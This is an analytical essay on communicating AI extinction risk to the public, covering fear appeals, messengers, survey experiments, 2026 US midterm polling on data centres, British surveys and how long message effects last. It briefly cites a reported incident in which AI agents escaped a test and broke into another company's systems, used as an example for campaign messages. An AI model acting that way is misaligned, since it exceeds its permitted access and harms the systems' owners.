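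A frightening message can still work without offering a remedy. The dissertation's fear article covered only the risks, yet it raised support for regulation, and it raised support for a pause more than the other articles did. This is some evidence against Trippenbach and colleagues' expectation that people turn away from reminders of death.

Studies of climate change give some indirect support for including a remedy. In a survey of 418 Britons, those who felt fear were more supportive of climate policies, but those who felt dread were less supportive. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports that each extra point of motivation to act was associated with 0.57 points more support for climate policy, and each extra point of fear with 0.25 points more. But these are correlations, and people who already support a policy are likely to feel more motivated to act.

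Writing about climate change, McQueen (2018) argues that fear appeals have more strengths than their critics think, and that supporters of hope appeals have not yet faced the dangers of their own approach. In the dissertation, for example, readers who felt more hopeful were less supportive of a pause, perhaps because they thought other people had the problem in hand. A campaigner who wants a halt to AI development should therefore avoid reassuring readers that researchers are making good progress. She can say instead that a law could prevent the disaster but no one has passed it yet.

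Readers also have to believe in the remedy. In Engagious' focus groups, conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals expected companies to break the rules or the government to enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if America did, but most of them supported a binding international agreement. Campaigners may therefore need to propose a different remedy to each audience, or at least answer each audience's objections.

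### Who delivers the warning

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested whether 2,142 Americans would find a warning more persuasive from a scientist than the same warning from a journalist. Four groups read either good or bad news about AI's effects on the environment, from either a scientist or a journalist, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

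| | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| Good news | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Bad news | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The figures are differences from the control group. People given good news and people given bad news ended up about 50 points apart, but the messenger made a difference of at most 2 points. The messenger had a statistically significant effect on only one of the many outcomes measured, people's preference for a fridge with AI (p = 0.036). With so many outcomes, one such result is to be expected by chance.

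The bad news also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points, although the text was about energy and emissions. A message about an everyday harm can apparently make people more pessimistic about AI as a whole. The good news had no comparable effect.

The messenger may still matter in other cases. The journalist in the experiment was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions had the authority of science behind them. Golin and Rauh also found little difference between Oxford economists and ordinary workers as messengers, but neither study included a messenger with an obvious stake in the subject, such as the head of an AI company.

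Engagious' first script relied on such messengers and failed to convince conservatives. For its second round of focus groups in August 2026, Engagious replaced them with an account of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a "sizable persuasive effect" and made future catastrophes seem plausible.

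This suggests that a campaigner should replace a famous name with a real event, but the evidence is weak. Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, and it changed other things between the rounds. The second script acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it said AI was dehumanising people, where the first had said AI was making them dumber. Any of these changes could have helped.

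A messenger can also matter because of the size of their audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that AI safety campaigners have begun paying online creators to spread their warnings. One group's own YouTube channel had received just over 8,000 views since the start of 2025, whereas a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million. If a message raises concern by the same small amount whoever delivers it, campaigners should choose the messenger with the most viewers. But views don't show that anyone changed their mind, so campaigners would still have to test the message itself.

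### What experts can truthfully be said to think

Experts disagree about the danger of extinction from AI, though some campaigners would like to say that they agree. Field surveyed experts to find out why they disagree.

Experts also seem less worried than the public about AI in general. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compared how 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the public judged 71 possible developments in AI. The experts thought them more likely to happen within ten years, but rated them less risky (19.3 percent on average, against 34.7) and more useful. An honest summary of the experts' views might therefore make a worried reader less worried.

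The campaigner can still report who has warned of the risk. Saying that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the CAIS statement is accurate and doesn't imply that most of their colleagues agree.

### Alongside pandemics and nuclear war

The CAIS statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war might help by conveying the scale of the danger. As Rethink Priorities points out, a reader who is told only that AI is a serious risk may think of lost jobs, and the comparison rules out that reading. But it might also provoke disbelief, and many people who rejected the statement said other dangers mattered more.

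Readers may also take the comparison to mean that AI is exactly as dangerous as nuclear war, that it belongs in the same broad class, or only that governments should deal with several large risks at once. The word "alongside" is consistent with all three claims, but the first is much easier to reject than the third.

Even a reader who objects to the comparison may become more worried. Rethink Priorities' researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether this happens. Among people who rejected the statement, younger people mentioned other priorities more often than older people did (43 percent versus 28 percent), so the effect may also depend on the audience.

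This would be easy to test. One group would read the full CAIS statement, another would read it without its last clause, and both would then rate their concern about extinction. Asking only whether they agreed with the statement would not be enough, because the two groups would be judging different statements.

Rethink Priorities suggests a different response to the common objection that the danger is too distant to worry about. A campaigner can explain that preparations have to begin well before the danger arrives, without claiming that it will arrive soon. This message also needs testing.

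### The case against stories of AI acting alone

The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social problems, would advise against much of this. It thinks the public already sees AI as an independent force opposed to humanity, and that this view keeps people from understanding how humans design and use AI. Readers who believe that machines are taking over by themselves may not see what a law could do about it. They may also overlook present harms, such as police software that sends more patrols to Black neighbourhoods because past arrest data reflect over-policing.

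FrameWorks therefore recommends defining AI as "a computer process that is used for identifying patterns in large amounts of data". It also suggests saying that AI is not conscious, explaining that people are involved at every stage, and giving concrete examples of injustice. In interviews and focus groups, people who had talked about AI taking over society seemed reassured when they read that AI is not conscious, and they then talked more about how people could control it.

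FrameWorks Institute's methods supplement describes research with 8,255 people, but most of them took part in surveys that did not test the claim about existential fear. The three survey experiments ran from July 2022 to March 2023 and used 32 texts, all about understanding AI and its biases. None warned of extinction or of AI acting alone. The evidence on existential fear comes mainly from 100 short interviews and the six small discussion groups. A smaller survey of 250 people found that some definitions made respondents focus less on AI as a conscious being, but no group in that survey read an extinction message either.

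The supplement's charts show modest effects on understanding. Two texts about human involvement reduced agreement that AI doesn't need humans by 4.4 and 6.2 percent compared with the control group, but only one of these results was statistically significant. A text saying that AI echoes the biases of the powerful produced a 6.5 percent increase in agreement that biased generative AI causes harm. The researchers also asked about support for policies, but none of the charts shows an effect on it. These experiments don't show that talk of autonomous AI hinders reform, though FrameWorks may be right that it does.

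The Oxford dissertation gives some evidence to the contrary, since all three of its articles on existential risk raised support for a federal agency. Both could be right about different reforms, because an extinction message might win support for an agency that tests powerful systems without raising support for rules against biased data. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, describing AI in human terms had little or no immediate effect on what people thought of it, which is a reason to doubt that such descriptions do much harm.

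FrameWorks also treats fear of extinction as part of the misconception that AI is conscious. But people can fear extinction without believing that AI is conscious. A system could pursue a harmful goal without feeling anything, much as a missile can hit its target without wanting to. So telling people that AI isn't conscious may reassure them even though it isn't a good reason to be calm.

A campaigner can still use part of FrameWorks' advice. A story in which "AI decides to destroy us" leaves out the companies that build the systems and the governments that allow them to. Saying that companies are building machines they may not be able to control describes the same danger but tells readers whom to hold responsible.

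### Rewriting an extinction message

Suppose the campaigner starts with this draft:

> Experts agree that misaligned superintelligence poses an existential risk comparable to pandemics and nuclear war. Humanity must act before it is too late.

She first replaces the false claim that "experts agree" with one that names Hinton and Bengio. This makes the message more accurate, but Brodeur's results suggest it may not make it more persuasive.

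Next she replaces "misaligned superintelligence", which means AI that surpasses people at almost everything and pursues goals they didn't intend. Instead, she writes that companies are trying to build AI more capable than any person and don't know how to keep it under control. This wording is easier to understand and shows that people are responsible. She also changes "existential risk" to "human extinction", a slightly narrower term.

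She then adds the break-in at Hugging Face to show that AI agents have already done something their makers didn't intend. It was not an attempt to kill anyone, so she has to avoid suggesting that it was. Next she adds a short scene with one person in it, and makes clear that the scene is imaginary.

Finally, she replaces "humanity must act" with a specific remedy, and removes the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war because she has no evidence that it helps. The new draft reads:

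> Companies are trying to build AI more capable than any person, and they don't know how to control it. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test and broke into another company's systems. Future systems could be far more dangerous. Imagine Ana, a nurse on a night shift, when the monitors on her ward go blank and the phones stop working. She can't call for help, and the same thing is happening everywhere. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI scientists, say preventing human extinction from AI should be a global priority. We can still prevent it. A law could require independent safety tests and stop companies from releasing systems that fail.

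| Change | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|
| Describing one person | An experiment on other AI risks found a small effect (*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*) |
| Setting the scene somewhere familiar | Experiments on much stronger personalisation, not about AI risk (*The As-If Machine*) |
| Adding a real incident | Focus groups only (Engagious) |
| Adding a specific remedy | Reviews of other fear appeals (Maskell) and correlations in the Oxford dissertation |
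| Naming two scientists | None; an experiment on another subject found that the messenger made little difference (Brodeur and colleagues) |
| Showing that companies are responsible | Experiments on people's understanding of AI and bias, not on concern (FrameWorks Institute) |
| Using plainer words | None |
| Removing the comparison | None |

Only the first change is supported by an experiment that tested it in messages about AI risk and measured concern, and that experiment was not about extinction. The new draft is about five times as long as the old one, so more people may skip it. If the campaigner compared the two drafts and the new one did better, she would know which to publish but not which change had helped.

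If she can run only one more test, it should measure the effect of mentioning the remedy. She could give half her readers the new draft and the other half the same draft without its last two sentences, then ask both groups how concerned they are and how strongly they support safety tests. Mentioning the remedy might raise support but lower concern, because a danger that a law can prevent may seem less frightening.

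## From concern to voting intention, and whether the change lasts

Suppose 1,000 people read a warning about AI, and it worries 100 who weren't worried before. By election day, perhaps 50 of them are still worried. Ten of those 50 care enough about AI to weigh it alongside prices or immigration, and five of the ten notice that one candidate would do more about it than the other. Three of the five were going to vote for that candidate anyway. The warning has changed two votes, provided both people turn out.

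The numbers are invented, but they show how a message can raise concern by ten percentage points while changing only two votes in a thousand. If both voters switch from one leading candidate to the other, the gap between the candidates changes by four votes, or 0.4 percentage points, which is still more than the margin in some elections.

Survey experiments mostly measure how much a message raises concern at first. The evidence on what happens to that concern afterwards comes from follow-up surveys, issue polls, exit polls and petitions, none of which follow the same people from seeing a message to casting a ballot. A campaigner therefore has to estimate separately how much of the effect is lost at each stage, using results from different people and countries.

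### Two ways to ask about a vote

Pollsters find much higher support for a candidate who favours strict rules on AI when they ask about that position alone than when they ask people to choose between two candidates who differ on many issues, including AI.

To see why, call the candidate who favours strict rules A. Write D for how much a voter prefers A to her rival on everything except AI, g for how much more A would do about AI, and w for how much the voter cares about that. The voter chooses A when

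D + w × g > 0.

The direct question is only about AI, so D is zero and everyone who cares even slightly about AI rules says yes. In an election, other issues count too, so D matters again. Joan, for example, fears extinction but votes on prices. She prefers A's rival on everything else, so her D is −2. With g at 1 and w at 0.5, her total is −1.5 and she votes for the rival. If a message doubles w to 1, her total rises to −1 and she still votes for the rival.

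The message changes the votes only of people whose D lies between −1 and −0.5. If D is spread evenly from −5 to 5 across the electorate, they are 5 voters in 100. The number is smaller where most people strongly prefer one party. But all 100 would have said yes to the direct question, both before and after the message. If both candidates promise the same rules, g is zero, so raising concern by any amount doesn't change anyone's vote.

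Pollsters also ask whether a candidate's position on AI would make people more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Graham and Coppock found that people use such questions to express what they already think of the candidate, rather than how the position would affect their vote.

A better method is a conjoint experiment, which asks people to choose between pairs of invented candidates whose party, age and policies, including their position on AI, vary at random. Because the AI position varies independently of the other attributes, researchers can calculate how much it adds to a candidate's chance of being chosen. To test a message, they would show it to half the participants beforehand and see whether the AI position affected that half's choices more than the other half's.

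Borwein and others (2024), cited by Battiston and colleagues, found that candidates who promised to protect workers gained less support from the promise when the threat was automation or AI than when it was something like offshoring. This gives campaigners some reason to be cautious about messages on jobs.

### What American voters said in November 2026

Data centres were the AI issue that candidates fought over in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that they were a major factor for more than half of voters in the network's exit poll. But only 3 percent of respondents to an October NBC poll named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

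Both figures can be right, because voters could call as many issues as they liked a major factor. CBS News (2026) reports from the same exit poll that roughly nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. When voters had to pick one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

AI also ranked low among public priorities in polls before the election. Boudreau's *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (2026) reports that 16 percent of Americans named AI as a policy priority in September, more than double the share in December but still far behind the cost of living and jobs. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes the same order in an AP-NORC survey, and mentions another poll in which 72 percent opposed an AI data centre in their community.

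| Question | Answer | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Do you oppose an AI data centre in your community? | 72% | EconoTimes |
| Were AI data centres a major factor in your vote? | Over half | CBS News |
| Which policies should be a priority? | AI, 16% | Boudreau |
| What is the most important issue facing the country? | AI data centres, 3% | Reason |

Neither the second row nor the last shows how many people would have voted differently if data centres had not been an issue, though people may quote the second to claim that AI decided the election and the last to deny it.

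The figures are also very weak evidence of concern about extinction. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), survey researchers describe their August poll of 1,000 American adults, 65 percent of whom opposed data centres in their communities. Asked to explain their opposition in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life, 13 percent a broad distrust of AI and its industry, and 10 percent utility bills. Voters worried about their water supply and voters worried about superintelligence could all call data centres a major factor. A third of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI that October, but none of these polls measured how many of them voted because of it.

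### Did voters see a difference between the candidates?

The Democrats won control of Congress, and the August poll gives some evidence that opposition to data centres helped them. Among people who opposed data centres, 48 percent planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 percent for the Republican. Part of this gap arises because Democrats were more likely to oppose data centres. But opponents were still more likely to plan to vote Democratic after the researchers controlled for partisanship, ideology and demographic characteristics.

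This is a correlation from a single survey, and the influence could run the other way. President Trump strongly supported data centres, so people who had already decided to vote against his party had a reason to turn against data centres.

Evidence on which party voters prefer on this issue is mixed. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center issue* (2026) reports that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters. The figure comes from a Hart Research poll publicised by the advocacy group Climate Power, which has an interest in the result. Boudreau found in September that many Americans trusted neither party to handle AI and data centres. In the CBS exit poll, most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. In terms of the formula, their D was too negative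 for this issue to outweigh it.

Reason cites an analysis, posted on X, in which Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Its writer suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so Democrats could no longer stand out by opposing them. That would make g close to zero. Alternatively, candidates in difficult races may have been more willing to try a new issue. Comparing the winners' advertisements with the losers' can't distinguish between these explanations.

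Local ballot measures let people vote on a policy separately from other issues. Voters in 41 places decided on measures concerning data centres, most of them bans, pauses or zoning restrictions. The side opposed to data centres won 39 according to Reason and 40 according to Talking Points Memo. A ballot measure is a binding version of the direct question, since a Republican can vote to stop a data centre without voting for a Democrat. Campaigners who want to turn concern into votes should therefore look for places where people can vote on the policy itself. It is not known whether a measure about dangerous AI systems would do as well as one about a local data centre.

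Reason also defends the importance of data centres by arguing that voters feared they would raise electricity prices. Some of the people who named the cost of living may therefore have had data centres in mind. That is plausible, and it means that lists of issues can undercount AI. But a candidate could win these voters by offering cheaper electricity, without any policy on AI.

### The British survey and the billionaires

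UK Compass' *What the UK public thinks about AI* makes a similar argument about Britain and goes further, claiming that anxiety about AI is "reshaping the electoral map". Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights surveyed 2,911 British adults through YouGov in December 2025 and held focus groups. People who voted Labour in 2024 but were leaving the party were markedly more concerned about AI than those staying.

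The same survey gives good reason to doubt that AI was driving them away. When people named the issues that mattered most to them, 29 percent chose the cost of living and 23 percent immigration, while AI was in the low single digits. UK Compass replies that people meet AI through prices, job applications and health care without calling it AI. But losing faith in the government may itself make voters gloomier about AI. One survey can't show which change came first, and UK Compass acknowledges that AI isn't the only cause.

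It also proposes that trust determines which party worried voters move to, with those who think the state could still control AI moving to the Greens and those who have given up on the state moving to Reform UK, the right-wing populist party. Scotland doesn't fit this well. Reform gained 21 points there, more than anywhere else, but outright distrust of the government on AI was lower than in the East Midlands, where Reform gained 11 points.

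Survey respondents chose between reining in "the unchecked power of billionaires" and supporting business and engineers to drive growth. Overall, 63.5 percent chose the first and 27.1 percent the second. Green voters preferred reining in billionaires by 90 percent to 6 and Reform voters by 55 to 34, while Conservatives split almost equally. UK Compass concludes that campaigners could unite Green and Reform voters by presenting AI regulation as a way to rein in billionaire tech power.

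The quoted options don't mention AI or its regulation. They show that many people in both parties dislike the power of billionaires, but they don't test whether mentioning billionaires makes an argument for AI rules more persuasive. A Reform voter could want to curb billionaires and still reject a new regulator. The result also depends on the alternative offered, since a promise of lower bills might have been more popular than the option about billionaires, even though support for business wasn't.

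UK Compass calls this the only frame it tested that bridges the two parties. That is hard to believe, because in the same survey 78 percent said they would rather give the government powers to investigate, audit and halt risky AI systems than trust companies. Unlike the question about billionaires, this one is about AI. A majority of Reform voters very probably chose the government powers too. Reform's supporters made up about 23 percent of the electorate, so if fewer than half of them had chosen those powers, they would account for more than half of everyone who didn't.

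In a dial test, survey respondents also rated five policy messages from 0 to 100 for persuasiveness. Concrete messages about issues such as copyright and worker protection scored between 71 and 76, and one proposing an independent regulator scored 72.7. The best messages named someone responsible, a tangible consequence and a remedy. A hopeful message that named no one responsible and offered no plan did well while people were listening, but its ratings collapsed when they thought about it afterwards.

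That collapse is a good reason to ask people again, even a few minutes later. The advice about structure is less well supported, because five messages on different subjects differ in many ways besides structure.

UK Compass reports that messages about dependence on American technology did better than messages about existential risk, and offers an explanation from the focus groups. Researchers sorted the 48 participants by whether they thought institutions could still act on AI. Those who thought so tended to talk about the rich and powerful, an industry writing its own rules, and British sovereignty, while the others tended to talk about machines outrunning people, dread, and losing control over their own lives. UK Compass therefore advises campaigners to name the people responsible before describing the harm.

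This may be good advice for an extinction message, and it is easy to follow. But no one assigned participants to either way of talking, so people who already feel powerless may be more likely to describe AI as unstoppable.

### From an opinion to a signature

Battiston and colleagues' experiment with statements about AI and jobs measured action as well as opinion. Participants could choose an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition about AI. At the end of the survey, they got a link to the real petition on Change.org.

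Almost 43 percent said they would sign the petition, but only about 3 percent did. The polling company didn't allow the link to be shown until some time after people had made their choice, which may have reduced the number of signatures. The drop is still a reason for caution about every study that relies on what people say about their own actions. In the British survey, 57 percent of the most alarmed group said they had signed a petition in the past year, but nobody checked whether they had.

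The statements also changed opinions and willingness to act in different ways:

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8, not significant |

The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, describes the effects of the optimistic and balanced statements, but not of the pessimistic one, which is the closest to what a campaigner would write. The pessimistic statement persuaded a fair number of people to support government intervention, but did little or nothing to make them more willing to sign (the 95 percent interval runs from about −1.7 to +3.3 points).

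People over 65 may be an exception. The pessimistic statement raised their willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 7.7 points (standard error 1.9). The researchers looked at many groups, so this result needs a new test, but at about four standard errors from zero, it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

Battiston and colleagues asked why the parties had not divided over AI. Politicians' Facebook posts and party programmes hardly mentioned it, although most people wanted intervention. The experiment suggests that a party would gain little by taking an extreme position. Each statement mostly moved people who had initially disagreed with it, so it brought opinions closer together. The balanced petition received 52 percent of the actual signatures, the pessimistic one 36 percent and the optimistic one 12 percent. Parties may also hesitate because they don't yet know which of their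 voters will gain from AI and which will lose.

This applies better to the United States in 2024 than in 2026. The fictitious politician in the experiment had no party, so readers had no reason to reject his statement out of party loyalty. Real warnings now come with party labels, and the gap in concern between Democrats and Republicans has grown since the experiment. A message that would once have united the two sides could now divide them, depending on which politician repeats it.

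### How much is left after two months

Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again in December 2024 and January 2025, about two months after they had read the statements, and found no lasting effect. The four groups did not differ significantly in their demand for intervention (joint test, p = 0.80) or on any particular policy.

Such a result could mean that the effects had vanished or that the smaller sample couldn't detect what was left. If half of each effect had survived, the groups would look this similar only about 4 percent of the time, and if a quarter had survived, about 13 percent. These rough estimates assume that the 2,991 were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the original sample. Most of the effect had probably gone, but a small part may have remained. Nearly three-quarters of the original participants didn't take part in the follow-up,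 and the effects may have lasted longer or shorter among them.

The researchers point out that much happened in those two months, including Trump's election and the collapse of the German government. The control group lived through the same events, so the events alone can't have created or hidden a difference between the groups. But they could have given people so much else to think about that a few paragraphs on AI no longer mattered, as also happens with a leaflet during a campaign.

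In Scott Alexander's experiment on his blog's readers, by contrast, about two-thirds of the rise in concern remained after a month. His readers had spent much longer on an essay full of arguments, while Battiston's had read only three paragraphs. Battiston and colleagues cite the economist Stefanie Stantcheva's conclusion that the effects of bringing a subject to mind fade faster than those of new information, which would fit both results. But Alexander measured concern, while Battiston's team measured policy views. Alexander's readers would also have had plenty of reminders, because his blog often discusses AI.

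Campaigners can repeat a message before its effect disappears. Suppose each repetition raises concern by 0.3 points, and a share r of whatever has built up survives until the next one. After many repetitions, the level just after each message settles at

0.3 × (1 + r + r² + …) = 0.3 / (1 − r).

If two-thirds of the increase in concern survives from one message to the next, concern settles 0.9 points above where it started, three times the effect of a single message. If only a quarter survives, it settles 0.4 points above, and repetition adds very little. Both figures depend on the tenth message working as well as the first, a generous assumption because people have already heard the argument nine times.

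### When the other side answers

Opponents will also make their case, and its effect depends partly on when they make it. Druckman, who drew the distinction between equivalence and emphasis frames, and Dennis Chong, another political scientist, tested competing frames in experiments published in 2007. The experiments covered urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. They found that the quality of a frame mattered more than how often people heard it, and that competition between frames changed their effects but didn't eliminate them.

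In later experiments, published in 2010, Chong and Druckman separated the opposing messages by days or weeks. Most people then gave more weight to the latest message, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who thought a message through when they received it were more likely to keep the opinion it gave them. None of these experiments was about AI, but they suggest that voters can give more weight to a reassurance in late October than to a warning in September, even if the warning is the better argument.

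Battiston's balanced statement, which presented both sides about AI, kept more than half of the pessimistic statement's effect on demand for intervention (4.0 of 6.7 points). But people who read the balanced statement were 4.3 points less willing to sign a petition than people who read only the pessimistic one. Opponents of action may therefore only need to make the future look uncertain, without convincing anyone that AI is safe.

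A campaigner can test whether her message has a lasting effect on votes before she spends her budget. She would show the message to two groups and, a week later, send one of them the reply she expects from her opponents. A few weeks after that, she would ask both groups and a control group to choose between candidates. If the message still wins votes in the group that read the reply, that is much better evidence that it works than a rise in concern two minutes after reading.
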